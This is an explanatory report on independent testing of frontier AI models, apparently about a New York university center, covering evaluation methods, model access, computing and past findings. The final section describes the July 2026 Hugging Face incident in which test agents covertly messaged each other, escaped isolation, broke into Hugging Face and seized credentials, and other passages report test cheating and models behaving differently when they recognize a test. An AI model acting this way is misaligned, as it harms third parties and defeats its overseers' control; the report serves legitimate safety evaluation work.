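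Testers who adjust their instructions until the model does well on a particular set of tasks may end up with instructions that work only on those tasks. The International Network therefore recommends dividing the tasks into separate sets. Testers explore with two to five tasks, tune their setup on roughly 70–80% of the tasks, and keep the remaining 20–30% unseen for the final measurement. These shares are a rule of thumb, and a tester with thousands of tasks can tune on a smaller share.

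Safeguards complicate elicitation because a refusal hides what the model can do. A tester measuring ability would prefer a version with the safeguards turned off, which usually requires the developer's cooperation. Testers don't need that cooperation for open-weight models, which the center could run on Empire AI's machines. But testers who run a model themselves can accidentally weaken it, for example by compressing its parameters or formatting a prompt incorrectly. The guide recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap.

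### Running the trials and grading them

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Some variation remains even when testers turn this randomness off, because providers process requests in batches. Testers therefore run each task several times.

Testers don't have to run every task equally often. If a model has solved one task ten times out of ten and another five times out of ten, the next trial will usually tell them more about the second. The free tool in AISI's *Optimal stopping* uses this idea to save computing. Pilditch explains in *Knowing When to Stop* that testers keep sampling where uncertainty is high and stop where an estimate is precise or stable enough. A university center with a tight budget and a few weeks to test a model would benefit from this method.

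A test of agents also needs containment. During a routine cyber evaluation in July 2026, agents that AISI was testing took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given them access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters. A safe test needs to be cut off from the internet, which a realistic test of an attacker's abilities may need. AISI has also built SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark of whether agents can break out of their sandboxes, so Morrisett's project would have existing work to build on.

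Grading is simple when a program can check the result, as with the marked file in the hospital database. Long written answers, such as advice on a laboratory procedure, are harder to grade. Experts can grade them against a rubric, a list of what an answer must contain to earn each score, but this is slow and expensive, so testers often have another AI model grade the answers with the rubric and have experts check a sample of its grades.

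That check matters most when dangerous answers are rare. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 10 are dangerous. An AI grader that catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless answers would flag about 29 in total. The tester would report a danger rate of 2.9% when the true rate is 1%, and about two-thirds of the flags would be false. Experts could remove most of this error by reading only the 29 or so flagged answers.

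Testers also need to read the transcripts, the records of what a model did during a test. When AISI analyzed 6,390 of them, it found refusals and faulty tools as well as failures that reflected a lack of ability. A failure caused by a crashed web browser doesn't measure the model's ability. A pass can also be misleading if the model found a solution file that someone had left in the test environment. AISI has found cheating of some kind in all its cyber capability evaluations.

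### Four kinds of test

Most evaluations follow these steps, but different evaluations measure different things. Confusing one kind with another leads to bad conclusions, such as that a model is harmless because it refused to answer.

**Capability tests** measure what a model can do. One example is FrontierCyber, a benchmark from the security company Irregular in which models try to attack real software and hardware with a specific goal. Its challenges have four levels of difficulty, from Easy to Elite, so the test can stay useful as models improve. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model solved 63% of the Easy challenges and none of the Elite ones.

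**Behavior tests** measure what a model tends to do when nobody forces it. For instance, AISI's RealityTest checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when someone asks. Its questions follow the ways real users ask, in five languages and in both text and speech. A tester could study Wing's swarms similarly by giving a group of agents a shared job and some chance to break the rules, then counting how often they do. Results from a single agent may not carry over to a group, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the effects of many interacting agents as an unsettled research question. A model that recognizes a test may also behave better than it would in ordinary use, which is a bigger problem for behavior tests than for most capability tests.

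**Safeguard tests** measure how well a developer's protections work. In a basic test, testers send a model a fixed set of forbidden requests, some of them disguised, along with harmless requests on similar subjects. They include the harmless ones because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for an earlier model. But attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may notice repeated attempts and block the account, so a good test would cover the monitoring as well as the model.

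OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. Testers with ordinary and high-risk accounts could therefore get different results from the same model, so a report should state which kind of account the tester used.

**Controlled trials with people** measure whether a model makes its users more capable. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give only one group the model, and compare how many in each group finish a task. For the hospital example, the volunteers could be computer science students with no security training, and the task could be a week-long exercise on a simulated network. This method comes closest to answering the question policymakers usually have. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* warns that the results depend on who takes part, how long they have and which task they get. A week-long trial with students may not show what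 criminals could do with the model in a year.

Such trials also need a lot of people. Suppose 20% of volunteers succeed without the model and 30% succeed with it. With 50 people in each group, the difference would have a standard error (a measure of how much it varies by chance between trials) of about 8.6 percentage points, so the trial could easily miss a real 10-point effect. Researchers would need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Even a quick trial of that size would be a large undertaking for the center.

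Red teaming overlaps with these categories. A red team is a group of people, sometimes helped by programs, who try to make a system fail in ways its designers did not foresee. It can find weaknesses that no fixed list of questions would reveal, but it can't easily show how common they are, because it looks for failures rather than sampling ordinary use. A red team that finds nothing may have been unlucky, inexperienced or short of time, so its report should describe the members' skills and the hours they spent. Once a developer has fixed a weakness, testers can add it to a set of checks they repeat on each new model, as OpenAI does. This keeps old problems from returning unnoticed but isn't designed to find new ones.

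Some researchers also want fewer and longer tests. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what a model would do in real use, because they favor tasks that testers can specify precisely and grade by machine. They gave an agent one realistic job, to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, and it needed help only once. A single success cannot establish a success rate, but it can show that something is possible before any benchmark covers it. The center's affiliates could be good at designing such jobs because they know particular fields deeply.

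### How much can a result prove?

A model that refuses all *n* harmful requests in a test may still fail on others. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, a test with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

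| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that rate would mean in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

So after 3,000 trials without a failure, the tester still cannot rule out 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true number may be far lower, or zero. Even one answer that gives usable help with a biological weapon could be too many, though 1,000 mildly rude answers would hardly matter. Ordinary sampling is therefore a poor way to show that very rare disasters won't happen, and developers also need other protections, such as monitoring.

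The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 3,000 trials were 30 requests sent 100 times each, and the model always treated the same request in the same way, the tester would effectively have only 30 trials, and the upper bound would be about 10%. Attackers are a further problem because they look for requests that work rather than choosing them at random.

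Similar caution applies when a tester ranks models. Suppose one model solves 65% of 200 tasks and another solves 60% of a different 200. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.65 × 0.35/200 + 0.60 × 0.40/200) ≈ 0.048,

or 4.8 points. The 5-point gap is only about one standard error, while researchers usually look for about two before they call a difference real. A 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −4.5 to +14.5 points, so the second model could well be the better one. If the testers had used three-quarters of each set for tuning and kept only 50 tasks for the final measurement, the standard error would double to about 9.7 points.

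Giving both models the same tasks makes the comparison more precise. Suppose both solve 110 of the 200 tasks, the first model alone solves 20 more, the second alone solves 10 more, and neither solves the other 60. The scores are again 65% and 60%, but the standard error of the difference falls to about 2.7 points because both models face the same mix of easy and hard tasks. The evidence still falls slightly short of the usual standard, so a careful tester would report that the first model is probably better and run more tasks.

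Adding new tasks would help more than running more trials of the same ones. Repetition gives a better estimate of how a model does on those tasks, but the tasks themselves may be unusually easy or hard. NIST has tested a statistical method that accounts for this, using results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. The method treats each question as having its own difficulty, and in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than common techniques do.

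Test results also depend on what the tester counts. A model that solves a task in 20% of its attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. The 20% figure matters to a business that needs reliable work, and the 89% figure matters to an attacker who can try repeatedly without being caught. Both are correct, but a headline that gives one without saying what it measures can make the same model look weak or formidable.

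### What formal verification can prove

Every method described so far relies on examples. Formal verification, one of the fields the center plans to recruit from, uses proof, which has no sampling error and so avoids the 3/*n* problem.

Researchers have proved strong properties of ordinary software. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a proof that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C code, does exactly what its specification requires. The proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions, made no errors. Other researchers have since worked on those assumptions. Xavier Leroy led the development of CompCert, a C compiler with its own proof of correctness. When a University of Utah team tested a range of compilers with millions of random programs, it found errors in all of them, but CompCert's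 were only in the parts that its proof did not cover.

Neural networks are programs too, and researchers have proved some properties of small ones. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified rules for 300-neuron networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Later tools handle much larger networks, though mostly for narrow properties such as the stability of image labels. A frontier model has many billions of parameters and a practically endless number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 fragments.

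Better proof tools may eventually handle the size, but they would still need a precise rule. For the aircraft networks, engineers could write one in terms of distances, angles and speeds. A rule against helping with cyberattacks is much harder to write, because the same explanation of a software flaw helps both the person fixing it and the person exploiting it. The harm may also depend on factors outside the model, such as what a user already knows or how other agents respond.

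Morrisett's earlier work on RockSalt suggests that the sandbox around an agent is a more practical target for proof. Researchers could try to prove that nothing inside the sandbox can open a network connection except to an approved list of addresses. Such a proof would hold however clever the agent was, because it concerns the program that enforces the rule and assumes nothing about what the agent will try. But an agent could still attack an approved website that had a security flaw without breaking the rule, and if a test allowed access to the whole internet, the sandbox would block very little.

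## What model access and computing power does the center need?

Access to models is likely to limit the center's testing more than computing power will. Developers control access to most frontier models, and outside testers can learn only what that access allows. The center can use Empire AI's computers in Buffalo, but they don't give it any more access to models that run on a company's own servers.

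### What each kind of access reveals

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and the time testers have. A tester who gets access to a model's internals for only two days, with no explanation of how the developer trained it, will learn little.

| Access | What a tester can learn | Main limit |
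|---|---|---|
| The public product | How the model behaves for ordinary customers | Hidden instructions and filters shape the answers |
| A programming interface, safeguards on | How it behaves over thousands of automated trials | A refusal hides what the model can do |
| A programming interface, safeguards reduced | What it can do when it doesn't refuse | The tester sees answers but not their causes |
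| Internal activations or weights | How it arrives at an answer, and what it can do after more training | Developers of closed models rarely allow this |
| A model before release | Whether it is dangerous while the developer can still change or delay it | Testers often have only days |
| Company documents and staff | How the developer trained and tested the model, and why it decided to release it | Testers need ways to check what the company tells them |

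A programming interface, or API, lets a tester's software send requests to the model, which makes it practical to run many trials. But Charnock and colleagues warn that limits on the number of requests can leave testers with too few results for sound statistics.

Some developers give selected testers a "helpful-only" version of a model, which follows instructions without refusing. Testers also benefit from seeing the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which can show whether it failed a task because it refused or because it lacked the ability.

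Access to a language model's probabilities makes rare failures easier to study. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, or token. Suppose a model has a one-in-100,000 chance of beginning its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure, here are the steps." A tester who sees only the replies would need about 100,000 tries to expect one such case. With access to the probabilities, the tester could calculate that chance in one run by multiplying the probabilities of the phrase's tokens. This takes far less computation than sampling replies, but it doesn't show how often the model would agree to the request overall, because it might agree in many other words.

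Testers who have the model's weights, or learned parameters, can also train it further. A short round of training can remove refusals and bring out abilities that testers would miss with prompts alone.

Testing a model before release is more useful than running the same tests afterward because the developer can still act on the results. But in 2025 the UK AISI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest assessments that Charnock and colleagues describe take more than 20 business days.

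In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outside auditors to see training processes and governance records and to interview staff. Testing a model can't show whether the company softened an unwelcome finding before publishing it, or how its employees use a stronger, unreleased model. Even with all this access, auditors can't yet rule out serious deception by a company. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible.

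Developers have some good reasons to be cautious. Charnock and colleagues note that testers could use token probabilities to infer secret design details, such as a model's size, or use a helpful-only version to carry out a cyberattack. Common precautions include nondisclosure agreements, temporary accounts and on-site rooms for reading sensitive documents. These would be hard to apply to more than 80 scientists on many campuses, so a company would probably insist on a small, named team. It might also worry about public records requests because New York's Freedom of Information Law covers SUNY, although the law has an exemption for trade secrets.

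### Has any developer agreed to give the center access?

As of December 6, 2026, no developer has publicly agreed to give the center special access to its models, though a private agreement is possible. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually write a separate contract for each outside assessment, and the public rarely sees the terms. Developers can also influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether the results are published. A contract like that would make the center less independent, so the center should care about the right to publish as much as about technical access.

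The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. The lowest, access to a model's outputs and minimal information, might be enough for a minor update. They suggest the highest, full access to internals and comprehensive information, for a model with a sudden jump in capabilities. Based on public information, the center hasn't reached even the lowest level for closed models.

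The center can still do useful work as a paying customer of AI developers. Released products suit research on safeguards because they have the protections that real attackers face. The center can also run open-weight models itself, with complete access to their internals, and develop methods that it could later apply to closed models. According to Hell Gate, researchers at the center will assess the safety frameworks that developers submit under the RAISE Act, so it will also get some company documents through the state. But without a developer's help, the center can't warn the public about a closed model before its release.

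A customer must also accept the developer's terms of service, which commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards. Red teamers make such attempts all the time, and the company may be unable to tell a tester who asks for help with a pathogen from a criminal. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that these terms and their enforcement made some researchers afraid of lawsuits or of losing their accounts. They asked developers for a "safe harbor", a commitment not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create safe harbors as well, but only for testers who follow established good practice.

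Existing US law gives testers partial protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. The policy is about security flaws, so it may not cover a test of whether a model explains how to grow a pathogen. It also doesn't stop a company from suing or closing a tester's account. The center could ask each large developer for a written safe harbor, which should be much easier to get than access to model weights.

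### Empire AI's computers

Empire AI is expanding its computing power in three phases. The chip counts below come from *Empire AI*, Columbia University's guide for researchers who use the machines.

| Phase | Main AI chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 144 Nvidia H100 and 48 Nvidia H200 | Running since fall 2024, and larger since fall 2025 |
| Beta | 288 Nvidia B200 | Fully online since August 2026 |
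| Gamma | Not announced | Building under construction |

Beta cost $40 million. Governor Hochul's office says it has 11 times Alpha's capacity for training AI models (*Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online*, 2026), but Robert Harrison, then Empire AI's interim executive director, expected it to be up to about seven times faster than Alpha (*Alpha + Beta hardware (fall 2025)*).

Gamma will initially use up to five megawatts of power, and its building has a construction budget of $74.5 million (Obando, 2026, *Gilbane breaks ground on $74.5M Empire AI New York data center*). Chips like Beta's need nearly two kilowatts each, including the equipment around them, so five megawatts could run very roughly 2,500 of them. The schedule has slipped repeatedly. Empire AI expected to complete the permanent center in 2026 when it announced Beta. By August 2026 the governor's office expected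 completion at the end of 2027, and the current target for operation is late summer 2028.

Ten institutions share the two working machines. According to University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Cluster Information*, researchers submitted many more proposals in the last round than the system can support. Empire AI rations time in service units. An hour on an Alpha chip uses one unit, and an hour on a Beta chip uses two. Harrison (2025), in *Service units and allocations for Alpha+Beta*, put the yearly supply at about 6.3 million units, or 700,000 for each institution. An average project would get about 20,000, slightly more than one Beta chip would use running all year.

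The center's own allocation isn't public, but getting computing time will be harder than paying for it. Binghamton gets its time from SUNY's share, so the center may have to compete with projects at Buffalo, Stony Brook and Albany unless Empire AI sets up a separate share for it. A full institutional share would equal 40 Beta chips running all year and cost $350,000 at Empire AI's rate of 50 cents a unit. The center could easily pay that from its $30 million gift.

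Urgent work could be especially hard to schedule. *The Empire AI Alpha Fairshare and Performance Model* (Arias) describes a scheduling system for Alpha that puts fairness among institutions ahead of first come, first served. If the center had only a few days to test a new model, it might need the priority queue, which costs twice as much.

Empire AI also doesn't give accounts to external collaborators, which would presumably exclude any of the center's scientists who work outside the ten institutions. The machines aren't certified for sensitive data such as health records, although Columbia expects part of the system to qualify by early 2027. A developer would probably want much stronger security before it let anyone copy secret weights to a computer that hundreds of researchers use.

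### Hochul's claim about computing power

At the launch, Hochul said that the center's scientists would "harness the highest computing power anywhere outside the private sector". Taken literally, this is wrong, because several public supercomputers are much larger. The speeds below are rough peaks for the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, calculated from the chips' specifications.

| System | Location | AI chips | Peak operations per second |
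|---|---|---|---|
| Empire AI, Alpha and Beta together | University at Buffalo | 480 | 0.9 × 10^18 |
| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol, United Kingdom | 5,448 | 5 × 10^18 |
| JUPITER | Jülich Research Center, Germany | about 24,000 | 24 × 10^18 |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, California | about 44,500 | 44 × 10^18 |

By this measure, El Capitan is nearly 50 times as powerful as Empire AI's two machines together. It is a government computer, though academics can't simply book time on it because it is used mainly for nuclear weapons work.

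Hochul may have been thinking of university computers. In August her office called Beta "the most powerful academic research computer in the country", while Empire AI had called it "one of the most powerful academic AI supercomputers in the nation". Empire AI's wording is safer, because the University of Florida had announced a machine with 504 chips of Beta's generation, and the University of Texas at Austin was planning one with about 4,000, due in 2026.

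### Training a frontier model and testing one

The RAISE Act's threshold of 10^26 training operations also helps put Empire AI's size in perspective. Take 1,000 chips that can each perform 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, about the peak speed of a Beta chip. In a large training run the chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that peak:

1,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 10^18 operations per second.

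At that rate, 10^26 operations take 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years. Empire AI has 288 chips of this speed in Beta and 192 in Alpha that each perform about 10^15 operations a second:

(288 × 2.5 × 10^15 + 192 × 10^15) × 0.4 ≈ 3.6 × 10^17 operations per second.

| Computing available | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| All of Alpha and Beta | 8.7 years |
| One institution's share (40 Beta chips) | 79 years |
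| An average project's share (1.1 Beta chips) | 2,800 years |
| Gamma, if it had 2,500 chips like Beta's | 1.3 years |

Harrison gives Beta a peak of 1.44 × 10^18 operations a second, twice the figure used here. The higher number matches Nvidia's rating for "sparse" arithmetic, in which a chip skips half of the multiplications because they involve zeros. Most training can't use sparse arithmetic. If it could, Beta alone would need about 5.5 years instead of 11.

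Testing needs far less computing than training because testers only have to run the model. For each token, a model performs roughly two operations per parameter that it uses. An open-weight model that has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion of them for any one token, a common design, would need about 10^11 operations per token. An evaluation with 1,000 tasks, ten attempts at each task and 100,000 tokens per attempt would involve a billion tokens and about 10^20 operations, a millionth of the training threshold.

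At one byte per parameter, this model would fit in the memory of eight Beta chips. The chips would finish the evaluation in about 14 hours even at 10% of their peak speed, using about 220 service units, worth $110. The real cost might be ten times higher, because long transcripts take extra computing and chips sit idle while an agent waits for its tools. An average project could still afford several of these evaluations a year. Experiments that retrain models or study their internals would need more computing, but an institutional share should be enough for a substantial program.

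For a closed model, extra chips in Buffalo would make little difference. The weights stay on the developer's servers, so testers send requests over the internet and the developer's machines produce the answers. Empire AI could run the simulated computer network for a hacking test, or an open-weight model that grades the answers, but the center would have to buy the answers from the developer. At $10 per million tokens, the same billion-token evaluation would cost $10,000. A developer might offer free use, but it could withdraw the offer if it disliked the results. The center would do better to pay, since it can afford dozens of these tests a year at that price.

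## What have independent tests found, and what have they missed?

The center has no results yet, so the best guide to what it could add is the record of existing independent testers of AI models. They have confirmed some of the developers' most serious warnings and found flaws that the developers missed. But most of their results have become outdated within months as newer models came out.

### A simulated company network

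On December 1, 2026, the UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network it had built. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network had stronger security than AISI's earlier cyber ranges and, unlike them, no planted route for the models to find.

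The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The models started without a login, on a machine connected to the network, and were told only to take administrative control of the company's research systems.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
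|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and cost about $50. Some headlines used the five-hour figure, but the median is a better guide to what an attacker could expect.

AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. The network had automated protection but nobody watching for intruders, and it had no cloud services or real users. AISI had also set up the router incorrectly, which Zorz explains let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The test is therefore strong evidence that the models can move through a well-built network once inside, but much weaker evidence that they can get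 in from outside. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models might have done better with a bigger budget, better tools or a human partner.

OpenAI had already given both models its highest rating for cyber risk, "Critical". OpenAI says a model can earn that rating by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI found that its own results supported the rating. That confirmation is useful because a company can have commercial reasons to exaggerate a model's power as well as to play down its dangers.

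The security company Irregular had reached a more reassuring conclusion about GPT-6 Astra in September. It reported that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". Both findings may be right, since the two testers used different targets and AISI's had the router error. But a state official who had read only Irregular's report would have had a very different idea of the model from one who had read only AISI's, which is a good argument for having several testers.

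Models solved this test before AISI could publish it. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Once a model passes a test every time, the test can measure its successor's improvement only in time and cost. If the center built its own range, it would have to start building a replacement almost immediately.

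### Novices in a biology laboratory

AISI measured what models can do by themselves. For biological weapons, a more pressing question is how much a model helps a person with little training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial on this question. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to work on tasks that modeled the laboratory work involved in producing a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

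Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

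On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably helped a little, but probably did not triple the chance of success.

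The trial showed that a model's scores on written tests of biological knowledge can be a misleading sign of how much it will help novices. Models had by then outscored experts on such tests, and some people had used the scores that way. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video teaches hand skills better than text does.

The trial also offers a model for accepting industry funding. One of its two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design or conduct. The researchers also registered their plan in advance.

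This result has weakened with time more than any other here. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, and the models tested were already old when the paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate. Later models tend to keep dangerous abilities, so evidence of such an ability usually stays relevant. But the next release may be able to do what earlier models couldn't, so the center would have to repeat trials like this one, at considerable expense.

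### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations, by researchers from AISI, Oxford and two other universities. In three of the experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The AI models moved opinion further than every group of human persuaders.

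| Human persuaders | AI's lead (points on the 100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI model increased it by 21.3 pence.

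The most useful finding for policy may be that AI's lead came from the length and speed of its replies. The models wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI model to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

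But the AI models' effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. The participants had also agreed to long conversations with strangers for pay, which few voters would do.

This study tested models from four companies against the same human opponents, a comparison that developers' reports on their own models rarely include. Newer models have replaced those tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but the study's main conclusion should last. The older models had already beaten very good human persuaders, and stronger successors are unlikely to reverse that result.

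A university could do this kind of work well because it takes careful experimental design and thousands of participants, and much of it requires only the public version of a model.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

CAISI, the US government's testing center, evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model was about eight months behind the leading American ones on CAISI's combined measure of ability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. An outside estimate of the gap is more credible than a developer's own because few companies publicize how far they trail their rivals.

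Estimates like this depend heavily on the test. In August, AISI put open-weight models about seven months behind the best closed ones on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder. The article's headline gave a gap of four months for cyber performance more generally. CAISI's result also soon became out of date as a measure of Chinese AI. The developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, about two months after the DeepSeek test, and CAISI had to assess that model too.

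In an earlier evaluation in 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model, GovConExec reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said in a statement published by NIST that "American AI dominates". The measurements may be sound, but such a political announcement gives skeptics a reason to doubt them. New York's center will face the same problem if the governor announces its findings.

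CAISI already ranks open-weight models, so New York's center would add more by studying what a ranking doesn't measure, such as how easily someone can remove a model's safeguards.

### When a test changes a product

Outside tests do the most good when a developer fixes what the testers find. In July 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. By exploiting these flaws and tricking the AI agent, an attacker could have taken over the computer it was using and impersonated the customer on other websites. OpenAI later reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day.

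The evidence from 2026 is less clear. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resists misuse partly because internal and external testers looked for ways around its safeguards and the company fixed the weaknesses they found, but outsiders can't tell how much the external testers contributed. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI also told The Guardian it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards after AISI had tested it. AISI ran those tests from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI published its safety report on the model on November 17. Four days is little time to redesign safeguards, so OpenAI had probably already planned much of the tightening.

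In each of these cases, the testers had a working relationship with the developer. Without one, the center could still find flaws in public products and report them privately, as security researchers often do, but it would need a contact at the company who takes its reports seriously.

### What outside testers have missed

Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that developers often run more advanced models inside the company than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. One such model, which OpenAI never intended to release, was chiefly responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face. Tests of OpenAI's public products would not have covered it. Since then, OpenAI has required models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them internally. This is an improvement, but the company runs the evaluation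 itself. The center's tests will also miss internal models unless developers give it access to them.

**Weak elicitation.** AISI acknowledged in August that its cyber tests might slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it had not tuned its setup for them. In the Zero Energy test, GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different instructions. In the biology trial, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded a picture to a model, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have got them better advice.

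**Models that recognize a test.** In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from those of ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would correctly pick out the test about 83% of the time, somewhat less often than people did. That same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models were less likely to secretly take forbidden actions when reminded that they were being tested, and more likely to do so when led to believe that they were not.

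**Leaked answers.** GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of skill at attacking software. The score fell to 39% when OpenAI used a version rebuilt from flaws discovered in the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training. The newer flaws may also be harder, so the drop doesn't measure leakage alone, but it shows that a perfect score on published tasks can reveal little about a model's skill. Even private tasks like Zero Energy can leak if the tester publishes enough detail for others to check the work.

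### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an OpenAI test caused harm. The company was measuring how well several of its models, with reduced safeguards, could attack software. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages, got online, and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training began leaving messages for one another in a shared company system in May. One internal team noticed some of this activity late that month, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know what it meant. Their repair happened to erase the messages. The tests then resumed, and by July 8 the agents were in contact again.

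The test's design was part of the cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may have been impossible. About 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among these 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some took more risks the longer they worked. In its written reasoning, one agent called an attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" and then continued.

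Many agents had already worked out the right answers from the test's published code. They kept attacking because they had also read the paper describing the test and believed the grader would check how they found each answer. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the break-in didn't raise their scores.

The known damage was serious but limited. The agents got into a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and obtained several of its credentials, but the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with public models or data. The agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset, used four accounts on other companies' services, and took control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

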